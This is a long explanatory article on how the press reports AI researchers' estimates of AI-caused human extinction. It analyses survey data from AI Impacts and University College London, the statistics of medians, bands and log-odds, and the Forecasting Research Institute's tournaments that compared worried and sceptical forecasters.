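# Near-certain and near-zero estimates in news coverage of AI extinction risk

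## The claim and how it can be tested

Researchers disagree widely about how likely artificial intelligence is to cause human extinction, and journalists often convey the disagreement by quoting individual researchers' estimates. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who works on AI safety, puts the chance at 99 percent or more. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and former chief AI scientist at Meta, puts it at effectively zero. The typical researcher holds neither view. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked people who had published at leading AI venues for their estimates, and the median answer was 5 percent.

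An academic paper, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), also uses the Yampolskiy–LeCun pairing to introduce a survey of AI experts. The complaint about news coverage is that it gives such pairs far too much attention, leading readers to think the profession is split between people sure of disaster and people sure of safety. That may be right, but some widely repeated figures are far from both zero and certainty. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) mentions the two men alongside Elon Musk, at around 20 percent; Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, at 10 to 25 percent; and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, at 10 to 20 percent.

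### What a p(doom) is

People who discuss the risk use "p(doom)" to mean a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. The term follows the mathematical notation for the probability of an event.

The suspicion that alarming figures get more attention than they deserve is about as old as the term "p(doom)". The programmer Tim Tyler was probably the first to write the term, in a May 2009 comment on LessWrong, a web forum whose members like to reason in explicit probabilities. Tyler was a sceptic, and by "doom" he meant the end of the world from any cause. He wondered why people had overestimated p(doom) so consistently, and one of his guesses was that frightening numbers attract attention. People had noticed, for example, when the astronomer Martin Rees mentioned a probability of one half in a book.

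For more than a decade, LessWrong's readers and some AI researchers used p(doom) as shorthand. The term reached the press in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and Hinton and another prominent researcher, Yoshua Bengio, began to warn the public. By the end of that year, Business Insider was explaining it to general readers as a score out of 100, with around 80 making you a "doomer". The idea reached a much larger audience in September 2026, when a resignation post by the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon drew more than 110 million views. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic among people who had just learned that AI researchers routinely estimate the odds of extinction.

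Some people use the term loosely. The campaign group PauseAI, whose *List of p(doom) values* collects estimates from well-known people, warns that they mean different things by doom and often leave out the time horizon. A chart from Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* includes a similar caution and a note that some estimates are conditional, meaning they apply only if something else happens first. One participant in the LessWrong discussion *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* complained that the term blurs AI takeover, human extinction and the loss of everything valuable in the future, which probably deserve very different numbers. In 2023, for example, Paul Christiano, who had led alignment work at OpenAI, gave two estimates, either of which a reporter could print as his p(doom). He put roughly 20 percent on an AI takeover and close to 50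 percent on humanity having irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of building powerful AI.

A bare number leaves out much of Yampolskiy's estimate. His estimate assumes that people build general superintelligence, in which case he sees no good long-term outcome. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, the host asks him how likely such a system is to destroy civilisation, and Yampolskiy first asks over what period. His bad outcomes also include some in which humans survive but no longer run their own affairs, like animals in a zoo. He could still consider extinction itself very likely, but these details mean that he and a survey respondent may be answering different questions.

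### Medians, means and bands

Suppose that ten researchers give the following answers, in percent: 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 5, 10, 15, 30, 90.

The median is the value with half the answers on either side. With ten answers, it falls midway between the fifth and the sixth, so here it is 5. The mean, or arithmetic average, is the total of 161 divided by ten, which is 16.1, more than three times the median. Most of the gap comes from the one researcher who answered 90. Without that answer, the mean drops to 7.9 while the median stays at 5. Statisticians call a set of answers like this right-skewed because most are low and a few are much higher.

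The real survey answers are distributed in roughly the same way. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) used the data from Grace and colleagues' survey and found that the middle 90 percent of answers ranged from 0 to 70 percent, and that the mean was 16.2 percent, compared with the median of 5 percent.

Ten other researchers might answer 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 95, 95, 99, 99, 99. This group has split into two camps, and its answers are bimodal, meaning they form two separate peaks with few answers (here none) between them. The median is 48 and the mean is 48.9, but nobody gave an answer close to either.

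A reporter who interviewed only the person with the most extreme estimate at each end would get 0 and 90 percent from the first group and 0 and 99 percent from the second. The resulting stories would look almost identical, so a reader who saw only those two quotations could not tell which group they came from and might naturally guess the bimodal one.

Estimates can be sorted into four bands for counting. Near-zero estimates are below 1 percent, middle estimates run from 1 to 50 percent, high estimates are above 50 but below 90 percent, and near-certain estimates are 90 percent or more. Statements without a number count as near-zero or near-certain if their wording plainly means the same. The cut-offs are conventions. An estimate of 89 percent differs little from one of 90, and the middle band includes both people who are slightly worried and people who put the risk at 50 percent.

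Bands do remove some spurious precision. Field gives Yampolskiy's estimate as 99 percent, Axios as 99.99 percent, and TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity* as 99.999999 percent. Taken literally, the lowest estimate leaves humanity a 1 in 100 chance of survival and the highest a 1 in 100 million chance. Hardly any reader will care about the difference, and all three count as near-certain.

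Words are harder to sort than numbers. In Digital Trends' *AI pioneer says fears of existential threat are overblown*, LeCun answers no when asked whether AI will take over the world, which amounts to a near-zero estimate. But Axios quotes him as calling doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", and people disagree about how likely that is. Hinton's remark that extinction is "not inconceivable" fits no band. Ranges can also be hard to sort. If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* quotes Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, as saying "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", which just stays within the middle band. The alignment researcher Jan Leike's 2023 estimate of 10 to 90 percent touches three of the four bands. Anyone counting figures in the press needs a written rule for such cases before starting, and the totals may depend on that rule.

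### Three claims that people run together

"The media overplays the extremes" can mean at least three things, and any of them could be true while the others were false.

The claim can be about frequency, meaning that extreme figures appear in print more often than researchers hold them. Testing this takes a content analysis, which codes a sample of texts by fixed rules and counts the results. Someone would have to sample stories without regard to the numbers in them, record every estimate, and compare the share in each band with the share in a survey. Accurate coverage would still include some extreme figures. In the skewed group of ten above, one answer is near-certain, one is near-zero and eight are in the middle, so coverage in which a tenth of the figures were near-certain would represent that group accurately. In the real survey, the middle 90 percent of answers end at 70, so about one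 in twenty answers or fewer can be near-certain.

The result also depends on whose opinions serve as the benchmark. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people at a Harvard event on the subject gave a mean estimate of 50.5 percent before it began. Researchers answering nearly the same question had given a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The gap shows how much the answer can depend on who is asked, but it is weak evidence of how researchers' views have changed, because the attendees had chosen to come, the wording differed slightly, and more than two years had passed. Fridman puts the usual range among engineers who build AI systems at 1 to 20 percent, based on his impression from conversations with them rather than a survey.

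Comparing press coverage to a survey is also difficult because most survey respondents are unknown to the public, while reporters quote well-known people. If well-known people hold stronger views than the rest of the field, or became well known by holding such views, reporters could quote them accurately and still print an unrepresentative set of estimates. Counting those estimates would show the imbalance but not its cause.

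The complaint can also be that people with extreme views get the headline, the opening paragraphs and the longest quotations. A plain count of figures misses this prominence because it treats a number in a headline the same as one near the end. Altchek's Business Insider story, *Why this AI researcher thinks there's a 99.9% chance*, puts Yampolskiy in the headline and gives Fridman's 1 to 20 percent and a survey figure of 5 percent further down. A frequency count would make the story look fairly balanced, but few people who saw it in a news feed would remember it for the 5 percent.

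A content analysis can measure prominence if it codes headlines, the order of speakers and the number of words each speaker gets. Close reading of individual stories can also show how a headline relates to the text beneath it. But close reading can't establish how common the pattern is, because people tend to pick out striking stories. Prominence is not always a fault. Fridman says that most engineers he meets give much lower figures than Yampolskiy, and that he thinks it important to talk to people whose estimates are 70, 80 or 90 percent too. A long interview with an outlier is reasonable to publish if the audience knows that he is one.

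The claim about omission is that stories leave out the spread of opinion. For this claim, who is quoted matters less than whether readers also learn how many experts agree with them. A sentence that gives this information is a weight-of-evidence statement. TechRadar's story quotes LeCun and Yampolskiy at the two ends and Hinton, Bengio and Musk in the middle band, but it cites no survey. The closest it gets is a remark that most people involved in AI think it could end humanity, which is compatible with almost any distribution of estimates. Of the three claims, this is probably the easiest to check, since a coder only has to record whether a weight-of-evidence statement is present and its content.

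These counts don't measure what readers conclude. To measure perceived consensus, meaning how much readers think experts agree, researchers have to ask readers. The cleanest method is to randomly assign people to different versions of a story, such as one with the survey median and one without it, and then ask them what they think most experts believe. Lopsided coverage might matter little if readers already discount people who sound very certain, and a fairly balanced story might still mislead if readers remember only its two most vivid quotations.

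### Why "false balance" fits imperfectly

False balance means giving two positions equal room when expert support for them is very unequal. The standard example is climate reporting that set a climate scientist against someone who denied that humans were warming the planet, as though the field were evenly divided. Stories that set Yampolskiy against LeCun are partly similar, because they too may give readers the wrong idea of how expert opinion is distributed.

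In the climate case, though, one of the two people spoke for nearly the whole field, which neither Yampolskiy nor LeCun does. An editor could fix the climate story by cutting the dissenter or giving him less room, but cutting either man from the AI story would leave only the other, who is also unrepresentative. The AI story lacks the large group of researchers who think extinction is unlikely but far from impossible. They have no obvious spokesman, because an estimate of "about one in twenty" does little to rally people.

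The deeper difference is that climate scientists had measurements, and a reporter could check the two sides against them. Nobody has a comparable way to check a p(doom). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says that no "objective" probability of doom is accessible, and Hinton, whose own figure is among the most quoted, told CNN that anyone giving such numbers is "just making a wild guess". Grace and colleagues caution that their survey respondents are experts in AI but, as far as they know, have no unusual skill at forecasting. Wording can also greatly change the answers. Grace and colleagues cite work by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates' estimates differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was put, and were much lower when it included example odds for other unlikely events.

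The median of 5 percent measures expert opinion and is a poor measure of the risk itself. A newspaper that printed only figures close to 5 percent would represent the typical researcher well, but it would have misinformed its readers about the danger if Yampolskiy or LeCun turned out to be right. Yampolskiy could therefore argue that the press quotes him too little. A survey could not refute him, because it can only establish how many of his colleagues agree.

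## Surveys of AI researchers: how the estimates are spread

The survey behind the 5 percent median is also the best evidence of how many researchers agree with Yampolskiy or LeCun. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran it in October 2023. Katja Grace, who leads the work, and her colleagues published the final version of the paper in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2025. She had run very similar surveys in 2016 and 2022.

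The team collected the names of people who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences and in one leading journal. They found email addresses for 20,066 people, about 92 percent of the names. Of the invitations, 1,607 bounced, and 2,778 people (15 percent of those with working addresses) answered at least one question. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. The team offered $50 for the survey, which took about 16 minutes, because a paid pilot group had responded at a much higher rate than an unpaid one.

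Each respondent saw only part of the questionnaire. Nearly all got one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. All three were about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but they differed in the cause or time limit.

| Cause of the outcome | Answers | Median | Mean | Standard deviation | Interquartile range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
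| Future AI advances (the general question) | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 23 | 19 |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems (the control question) | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 26 | 29 |
| Future AI advances within the next 100 years (the hundred-year question) | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 22.2 | 19.9 |

The standard deviation is roughly the typical distance of an answer from the mean. The interquartile range is the distance between the quartiles, the values that mark off the lowest and highest quarters of the answers.

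### Where the answers lie

These summary figures confirm that the answers are right-skewed. The answers to the general question have a mean of 16.2 and a standard deviation of 23. If they were symmetrical around the mean, none could be above 32.4, because none can be below zero, and the standard deviation could be no more than 16.2. Since it is larger than that, there must be a long tail of high answers.

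The quartiles show the spread more clearly, but Grace and colleagues report only the distance between them, which is 19 percentage points for the general question. The lower quartile must be between 0 and the median of 5 percent, so the upper quartile must be between 19 and 24 percent. Because people tend to answer in round numbers, the quartiles are very probably 1 and 20 percent. That would mean about a quarter of the researchers answered 1 percent or less and about a quarter answered 20 percent or more. The same reasoning gives quartiles of about 1 and 30 percent for the control question and 0.1 and 20 percent for the hundred-year question.

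Near-zero answers seem to be more common than near-certain ones. On the general question, near-certain answers make up at most about 5 percent, and probably less, since the top 5 percent of answers start at about 70 percent. Near-zero answers make up at least 5 percent, because the 90 percent range that Kauk reports starts at 0, and perhaps as much as a quarter. On the hundred-year question, about a quarter of the researchers seem to have answered 0.1 percent or less, well within the near-zero band. The press could therefore reflect the field accurately if one in six of its figures were near-zero, but would overstate the near-certain group at least threefold if one in six were near-certain. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) links to the full set of anonymised answers, from which the exact shares can be counted.

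Another question, which almost every respondent answered, produced similar results. It asked them to assume that someone will eventually build "high-level machine intelligence", machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100 percent among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for "extremely bad" was 5 percent and the mean was 9 percent. About 38 percent of respondents gave it at least 10 percent, but only one in ten gave it at least 25 percent. The lower mean may partly reflect the format, since anyone who puts 95 percent on one outcome has only 5 percent left for the other four.

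A debate between an optimist and a pessimist poorly represents most researchers' views. Grace and colleagues found that 64 percent gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Of the 68 percent who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, nearly half still gave at least a 5 percent chance to something as bad as extinction. Most of the pessimists gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely good outcome.

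The survey would probably have shown two camps on extinction if they existed, because it did show them on another subject. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalysed the answers about when machines will be able to do every human job. For 2080 and 2100 the estimates are bimodal, with one large cluster near zero and another near certainty. For 2040 and 2060 most of the estimates are very low and a few are high, which is closer to the pattern for extinction. The paper covers only the questions about timing, but its recommendation that summaries give the range of the middle half of experts as well as a central figure also applies to extinction. A news story could easily say that the typical researcher puts the risk at 5 percent and that half of researchers put it between about 1 and 20 percent.

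### How far from 5 percent is extreme?

Whether Yampolskiy and LeCun are equally far from the typical researcher depends on the scale. If 0.01 percent stands in for LeCun's "effectively zero", then in percentage points his estimate is nearly typical, only about 5 points below the median of 5 percent, while Yampolskiy's 99 percent is an outlier, 94 points above it.

The other common scale uses odds. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 5 percent chance means odds of 1 to 19. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio.

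| Estimate | Odds | Log-odds | Distance from the median in percentage points | Distance in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 to 9,999 | −9.2 | 5.0 | 6.3 |
| 5% | 1 to 19 | −2.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 4.6 | 94 | 7.5 |

On this scale, the two men are almost equally far from the typical researcher. The scale is useful because evidence multiplies odds. If a discovery is twice as likely in a world heading for disaster as in a safe one, it should double the odds a person gives to disaster, whatever they were before. Each man is claiming to know a great deal that the typical researcher, at 5 percent, doesn't. That researcher would need about eleven discoveries of that strength to reach Yampolskiy's estimate, and about nine equally strong ones pointing to safety to reach LeCun's.

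Adamczewski gives an example of how averaging percentages can obscure large differences between low estimates. If one expert answers 10 percent and another answers 1 percent, the ordinary average is 5.5 percent. If the second expert instead answers 0.1 percent, the average falls only to 5.05 percent, even though that expert now thinks the event is one-tenth as likely. Averaging the log-odds and converting back to a probability gives 3.2 percent in the first case and 1.0 percent in the second.

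But in log-odds, small differences between extreme answers become large. The three versions of Yampolskiy's figure that have appeared in print, 99, 99.99 and 99.999999 percent, are 7.5, 12.2 and 21.4 away from the median in log-odds, although all three are about 95 percentage points away. An answer of exactly zero is infinitely far away. Adamczewski couldn't average the log-odds of the timing answers because so many estimates were effectively 0 or 100 percent that they alone would have determined the result.

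The right scale depends on the question. Percentage points are better for working out how many deaths to expect, and on that scale 5 percent is much closer to LeCun's figure than to Yampolskiy's. Log-odds are better for working out how much evidence a person would need to justify an estimate. But whether the press quotes a view too often depends on how many researchers hold it, and more researchers share LeCun's view than Yampolskiy's.

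Part of that difference comes from where the bands begin. The near-zero band begins just below 1 percent, which is 1.7 away from the median in log-odds, while the near-certain band begins at 90 percent, which is 5.1 away. A near-zero band equally far from the median would begin at about 0.03 percent and include fewer researchers.

### Objections to the survey

Some researchers think the survey exaggerates how worried the field is. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He also objected that some required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, which not every researcher accepts.

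That criticism applies to the question about five long-run outcomes. The three extinction questions don't include the assumption, and their medians are as high or higher. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace adds that half of the respondents answered questions about misinformation, inequality and other everyday risks before seeing any mention of extinction.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it. He complained that the survey asked about extinction without saying how it would happen. The results suggest that specifying this affects the answers. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. Yet people who were asked about loss of control gave higher estimates than people who were asked the general question. Their mean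 was 3.2 points higher, about 2.7 times the standard error of the difference (the amount it would typically vary by chance). The 2022 survey, with far fewer answers, found a larger difference in the same direction, 4.8 points. Naming a cause probably makes the outcome easier to imagine. A reporter could cite a median of either 5 percent or 10 percent from the same survey, depending on the question.

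Some people might also say 5 percent when they mean something tiny. Grace thinks this is unlikely, because someone who believed the chance was one in a million and wanted to give a whole number would write 0 or 1. But she suspects that many answers of 0 and 1 mean tiny fractions of a percent. If so, the median wouldn't change, but more researchers would fall in the near-zero band.

Critics also ask who chose to respond. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation and guessed that busy senior people would often do the same. Senior researchers did respond less often, and those with more than 1,000 citations were only 69 percent as likely to respond as the average person invited. Their lower response rate seems to have made little difference to the results. Of these researchers, 59 percent gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad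 outcome, compared with 58 percent of all respondents. The share was lower, at 48 percent, among people who had spent 20 years or more in their field. Mitchell also complained that AI Impacts left out the main conferences on AI ethics, which is harder to assess because nobody put these questions to the people who publish there.

Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents. People in industry were 61 percent as common among respondents as among nonrespondents, but the median estimate of extinction risk was 5 percent in both industry and academia. Women were underrepresented, and they tended to expect less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. People in Asia were somewhat less likely to respond, and researchers who had studied there as undergraduates had a higher median estimate, 10 percent. These biases are modest and partly cancel out.

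The most serious suspicion is that people who already worried about extinction were keener to take part. Researchers who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the issue did give a higher median, 9 percent. But among those who had thought about it only a little or very little, the median was still 5 percent, so the worried minority can't be responsible for it. (One table in the paper's appendix suggests a much bigger gap, with 71 percent of those who had thought a lot giving more than 10 percent to extremely bad outcomes. That is hard to reconcile with another table in the same appendix, where the median for people who had thought more is 5.)

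Of the people who began answering, 95 percent reached the end, so very few left partway because they disliked the questions. Another 492 opened the survey and answered nothing. If all 492 had answered and given an extremely bad outcome a zero percent chance, the median for that question would have fallen slightly, to just under 5 percent. The 15,000 or so people who never opened the survey are a larger unknown, because their opinions can only be guessed at from the comparisons above.

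The median seems fairly reliable, but the shares of respondents at the extremes are less so, because a small group can change them a lot. If people working on AI safety responded more often, as Grace thinks they probably did, they may have increased the number of very high estimates. Researchers who skipped the survey because they found the subject silly would have given estimates near zero. Both effects would make near-certain views look more common than they are and near-zero views look rarer.

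Earlier surveys by other teams are broadly consistent with this. Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, in which the median researcher put the chance of extremely bad outcomes at 2 percent. They also cite the Generation Lab's 2023 survey of 216 computer science professors, which asked how optimistic they were about where "we will land with AI in the end". Twenty percent were extremely optimistic and 2 percent extremely pessimistic. Optimism isn't a probability, but again fewer respondents were at the pessimistic extreme than at the optimistic one.

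### Why only 3 percent name extinction as their main worry

Results from a University College London survey appear to differ from those of other surveys. In the summer of 2024, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*) asked researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Respondents answered in their own words, and the team sorted 3,718 answers into categories. The most common were malicious use (10.6 percent), misuse (9.9 percent) and misinformation (8.8 percent), while existential risk made up 3.4 percent. The team sees this as a corrective to AI safety researchers' attention to long-term, speculative risks.

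The category excludes "alignment and control", which covers worries about whether AI will share human values and stay under human control and accounts for another 4.0 percent. It also excludes "disempowerment", at 1.0 percent, although one answer there, about the "eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI systems become more capable, is close to what AI Impacts was asking about. Adding these two categories to "advanced AI" and unspecified "safety" fears brings the total to at most 12 percent. The true figure is probably lower, because an answer could fall into up to three categories.

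Even 3 percent would be compatible with a median estimate of 5 percent, because asking people for their main worry doesn't show how likely they think their other worries are. A researcher who thinks there is a 1 in 20 chance that AI will eventually cause extinction could easily name misinformation as her greatest worry, because it is already happening and she may be able to do something about it. She could honestly answer "misinformation" in one survey and "5 percent" in the other.

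AI Impacts also found that researchers worry more about other problems than about extinction. When it asked about eleven possible problems over the next thirty years, 86 percent of respondents thought false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals came seventh. Most respondents still didn't dismiss extinction. The two teams' results don't conflict, because the 3 percent figure isn't the share of researchers who take the risk seriously, and the 5 percent figure doesn't mean that the risk dominates their thinking.

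O'Donovan and colleagues argue that the AI Impacts survey treats researchers as though they had privileged knowledge of the future, and that asking for a probability of extinction hides uncertainty and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. This is a strong objection to using the median as a forecast, and Grace largely accepts it. She describes the answers as rough guesses that different wordings can shift. But she argues that they are still worth having, because people had often assumed that nobody working in AI was worried about extinction, and the survey showed that they were wrong.

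The objection is weaker when the subject is what researchers believe. Answers ranging from 0 to more than 70 percent show that researchers disagree, and this is hidden only when someone reduces the answers to a single number. The open-ended question from University College London is better for learning which risks come to mind unprompted, but it can't be used to tell whether 99 percent is a common estimate.

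The two teams have also criticised each other's methods, and their argument over response rates is confusing because they count different things. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 people who had written AI papers, chosen at random from a much larger list, and offered no payment. They report a response rate of 7.6 percent, which is the share who started the survey. AI Impacts puts the figure at 4 percent, which is the share whose answers went into the analysis. O'Donovan's team excluded about a fifth of the completed surveys because they lacked a "yes" on the consent form. The table below gives the figures for both surveys as shares of everyone invited.

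| Stage | AI Impacts, 2023 (20,066 invited) | University College London, 2024 (99,516 invited) |
|---|---|---|
| Opened or started the survey | 3,270 (16.3%) | 7,595 (7.6%) |
| Finished it | 2,650 (13.2%) | 5,318 (5.3%) |
| Counted in the results | 2,778 (13.8%) | 4,260 (4.3%) |

AI Impacts did better at every stage. Its published response rate of 15 percent is slightly higher than the figure in the table because it excludes addresses that bounced. A low response rate doesn't prove that a sample is biased, but AI Impacts compared respondents with non-respondents, whereas O'Donovan and colleagues say only that some self-selection is likely. Their 3.4 percent is probably the right order of magnitude, but it would be unwise to rely on the decimal.

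### How current the figures are

AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024, but the results have been slow to appear. A forum user asked for something more recent in AlexChalk (2025), *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Grace replied in July 2025 that the results should be out soon. Her FAQ still listed them as forthcoming that October, and Kauk was still using the 2023 answers in November 2026.

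Those answers are now three years old. Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, the median extinction estimate on the general question stayed at 5 percent and the mean rose only from 15.7 to 16.2 percent, even though ChatGPT came out in between. Opinion may have shifted more since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems. In 2023, when AI Impacts asked what pace of progress would make researchers most optimistic about humanity's future, 35 percent chose a slower one. The questions differ enough that some of the increase may come from the wording.

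## Forecasting exercises and expert studies: whether there are two camps

AI Impacts' respondents spent about 16 minutes on the questionnaire, and some had hardly thought about extinction before. An editor who likes to pair someone who expects doom with a sceptic could reasonably say that the respondents' median estimate of 5 percent matters less than the opinions of people who have studied the question, and that those people fall into two camps. If they do, quoting one person from each camp is fair, and printing only a middle figure would hide their disagreement.

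Much of the evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events. It has twice brought worried and unworried people together to argue about AI, and both times they still disagreed widely at the end. This partly supports the editor, but most of the worried people gave estimates well below 50 percent, and very few would have agreed with Yampolskiy.

### The 2022 persuasion tournament

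The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out, and had 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of forecasting, mainly on short-term questions about politics and economics. The rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats or existential risk in general.

Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 in time to award a prize for it, so the organisers asked participants to predict what the other experts and superforecasters would say, as well as giving their own forecasts. The most accurate of these predictions earned the highest scores, according to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute. The organisers also gave prizes for good written reasoning. Over four stages, participants discussed the questions in teams and revised their forecasts. AI counted as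 causing extinction if it left fewer than 5,000 people alive.

| Event | Median of superforecasters (88) | Median of AI experts (29 or 30) |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| AI causes extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |

According to Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, the general existential-risk experts had the highest median for extinction from AI by 2100, at 4.75 percent. Some larger figures from the tournament are easy to mistake for AI estimates. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, for example, gives the median domain expert's chance of extinction as 6 percent, but that covers every cause, including nuclear war and disease.

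The AI experts' median for extinction by 2100 was 3 percent, about eight times the superforecasters'. In the bands used here, the typical superforecaster gave a near-zero figure and the typical AI expert a middle one. This difference is mostly between professions and doesn't show that AI researchers are split among themselves. Even after months of study, the typical AI expert was not close to certain of extinction. The experts' median was slightly lower than AI Impacts' 5 percent, although the tournament's question was narrower because it excluded disempowerment and stopped at 2100.

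Two medians can't show whether the forecasts formed two peaks. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* (Grilo, 2024) analysed 163 forecasts of AI extinction from experts and superforecasters together. Seven were exactly zero, six of them from superforecasters. Grilo gives the others as annual risks. When these are converted into risks for the whole period to 2100, the median is 1 percent, the middle 90 percent of forecasts run from about 0.0001 to 37 percent, and the highest is about 92 percent. Only about one forecast in twenty was therefore above 37 percent, and near-certain forecasts must have been rarer.

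The forecasts also varied widely within each group. On a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies the probability by ten, the AI experts' answers are spread fairly evenly from about 0.1 percent to near certainty, apart from two that are far lower. Among the superforecasters, the highest answer was roughly 100 billion times the lowest one above zero. Shendruk takes this kind of variation as a sign that the numbers are unsupported hunches. Whether or not that is right, the answers look more like a wide range of opinion than two camps.

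The organisers had hoped that participants would persuade one another. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that in four months of discussion neither the specialists nor the superforecasters changed the other's views much. They find this hard to explain if participants were carefully weighing evidence, but easier if participants were looking for support for what they already believed, with little risk of soon being proved wrong.

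Karger and colleagues also found that the strongest believers in AI risk overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be, even though they had months of contact with the other participants and a reason to guess correctly. Judging what others think is much harder for a newspaper reader who has only two quotations to go on.

Participants who were good at predicting other people's forecasts tended to give lower estimates of the risk themselves. Hadshar cautions against concluding from this that the lower estimates are more accurate. The superforecasters did better than the experts at this task only because they were better at predicting one another, and they are a fairly small social group who have often discussed forecasts together.

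Some of the tournament's short-term questions now have answers, but they don't settle who is right about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of them. Both the superforecasters and the experts underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, compared with the experts' 8.6 percent. Across all 38 questions, though, the two groups were about equally accurate, and a person's accuracy had almost no correlation with how worried they were about the long run.

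### Pairing the worried with the sceptical

Participants may have failed to agree because they hadn't engaged with each other properly. Discussing the results in *The Extinction Tournament* on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments that AI could cause human extinction, and that a couple of months of discussion, shared with a dozen other questions, wasn't enough to absorb them.

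The institute tested this in April and May 2023 with fewer people, who spent much more time on one subject. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), recruited 11 sceptics who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1 percent in the tournament. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts. They also recruited 11 worried people, AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, whom they expected to give estimates above 10 percent. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, had recommended many of this second group.

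For eight weeks the participants read background material, argued online and held video calls in pairs, each with one sceptic and one worried participant. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Everyone estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

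| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Mean at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Worried | 25% | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said this was because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4, a reason unrelated to the sceptics' arguments. Rosenberg and colleagues found that each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason they disagreed.

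These results are good evidence that informed people can disagree by a factor of more than a hundred and keep disagreeing. They can't show that the field has two camps, because the researchers chose people from the two ends. The same method, applied to the skewed group of ten imaginary researchers described earlier, would keep the answers 0, 15, 30 and 90 and discard the other six. Even with this selection, the two groups' ranges were close by the end, when the highest estimate among the sceptics was 2 percent and the lowest among the worried participants was 2.4 percent.

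The worried group's estimates also help show what serious pessimists tend to believe. Its members had thought hard about the danger, and others had picked them as people who could explain it clearly. None of them gave a near-certain figure, and the highest estimate was 65 percent at the start and 55 percent at the end.

### What the two groups disagreed about

Both groups thought AI would very likely outperform humans in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100, a point that often dominates public arguments about AI. The median sceptic put the chance at 90 percent and the median worried participant at 88 percent. The groups disagreed about how soon AI would be far beyond humans in everything that matters, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

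The difficulty of killing everyone explains only a little of the gap between the sceptics and the worried group. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked for the probability of AI killing more than 60 percent of humanity within five years, the median was 1 percent among the sceptics and 32 percent among the worried group.

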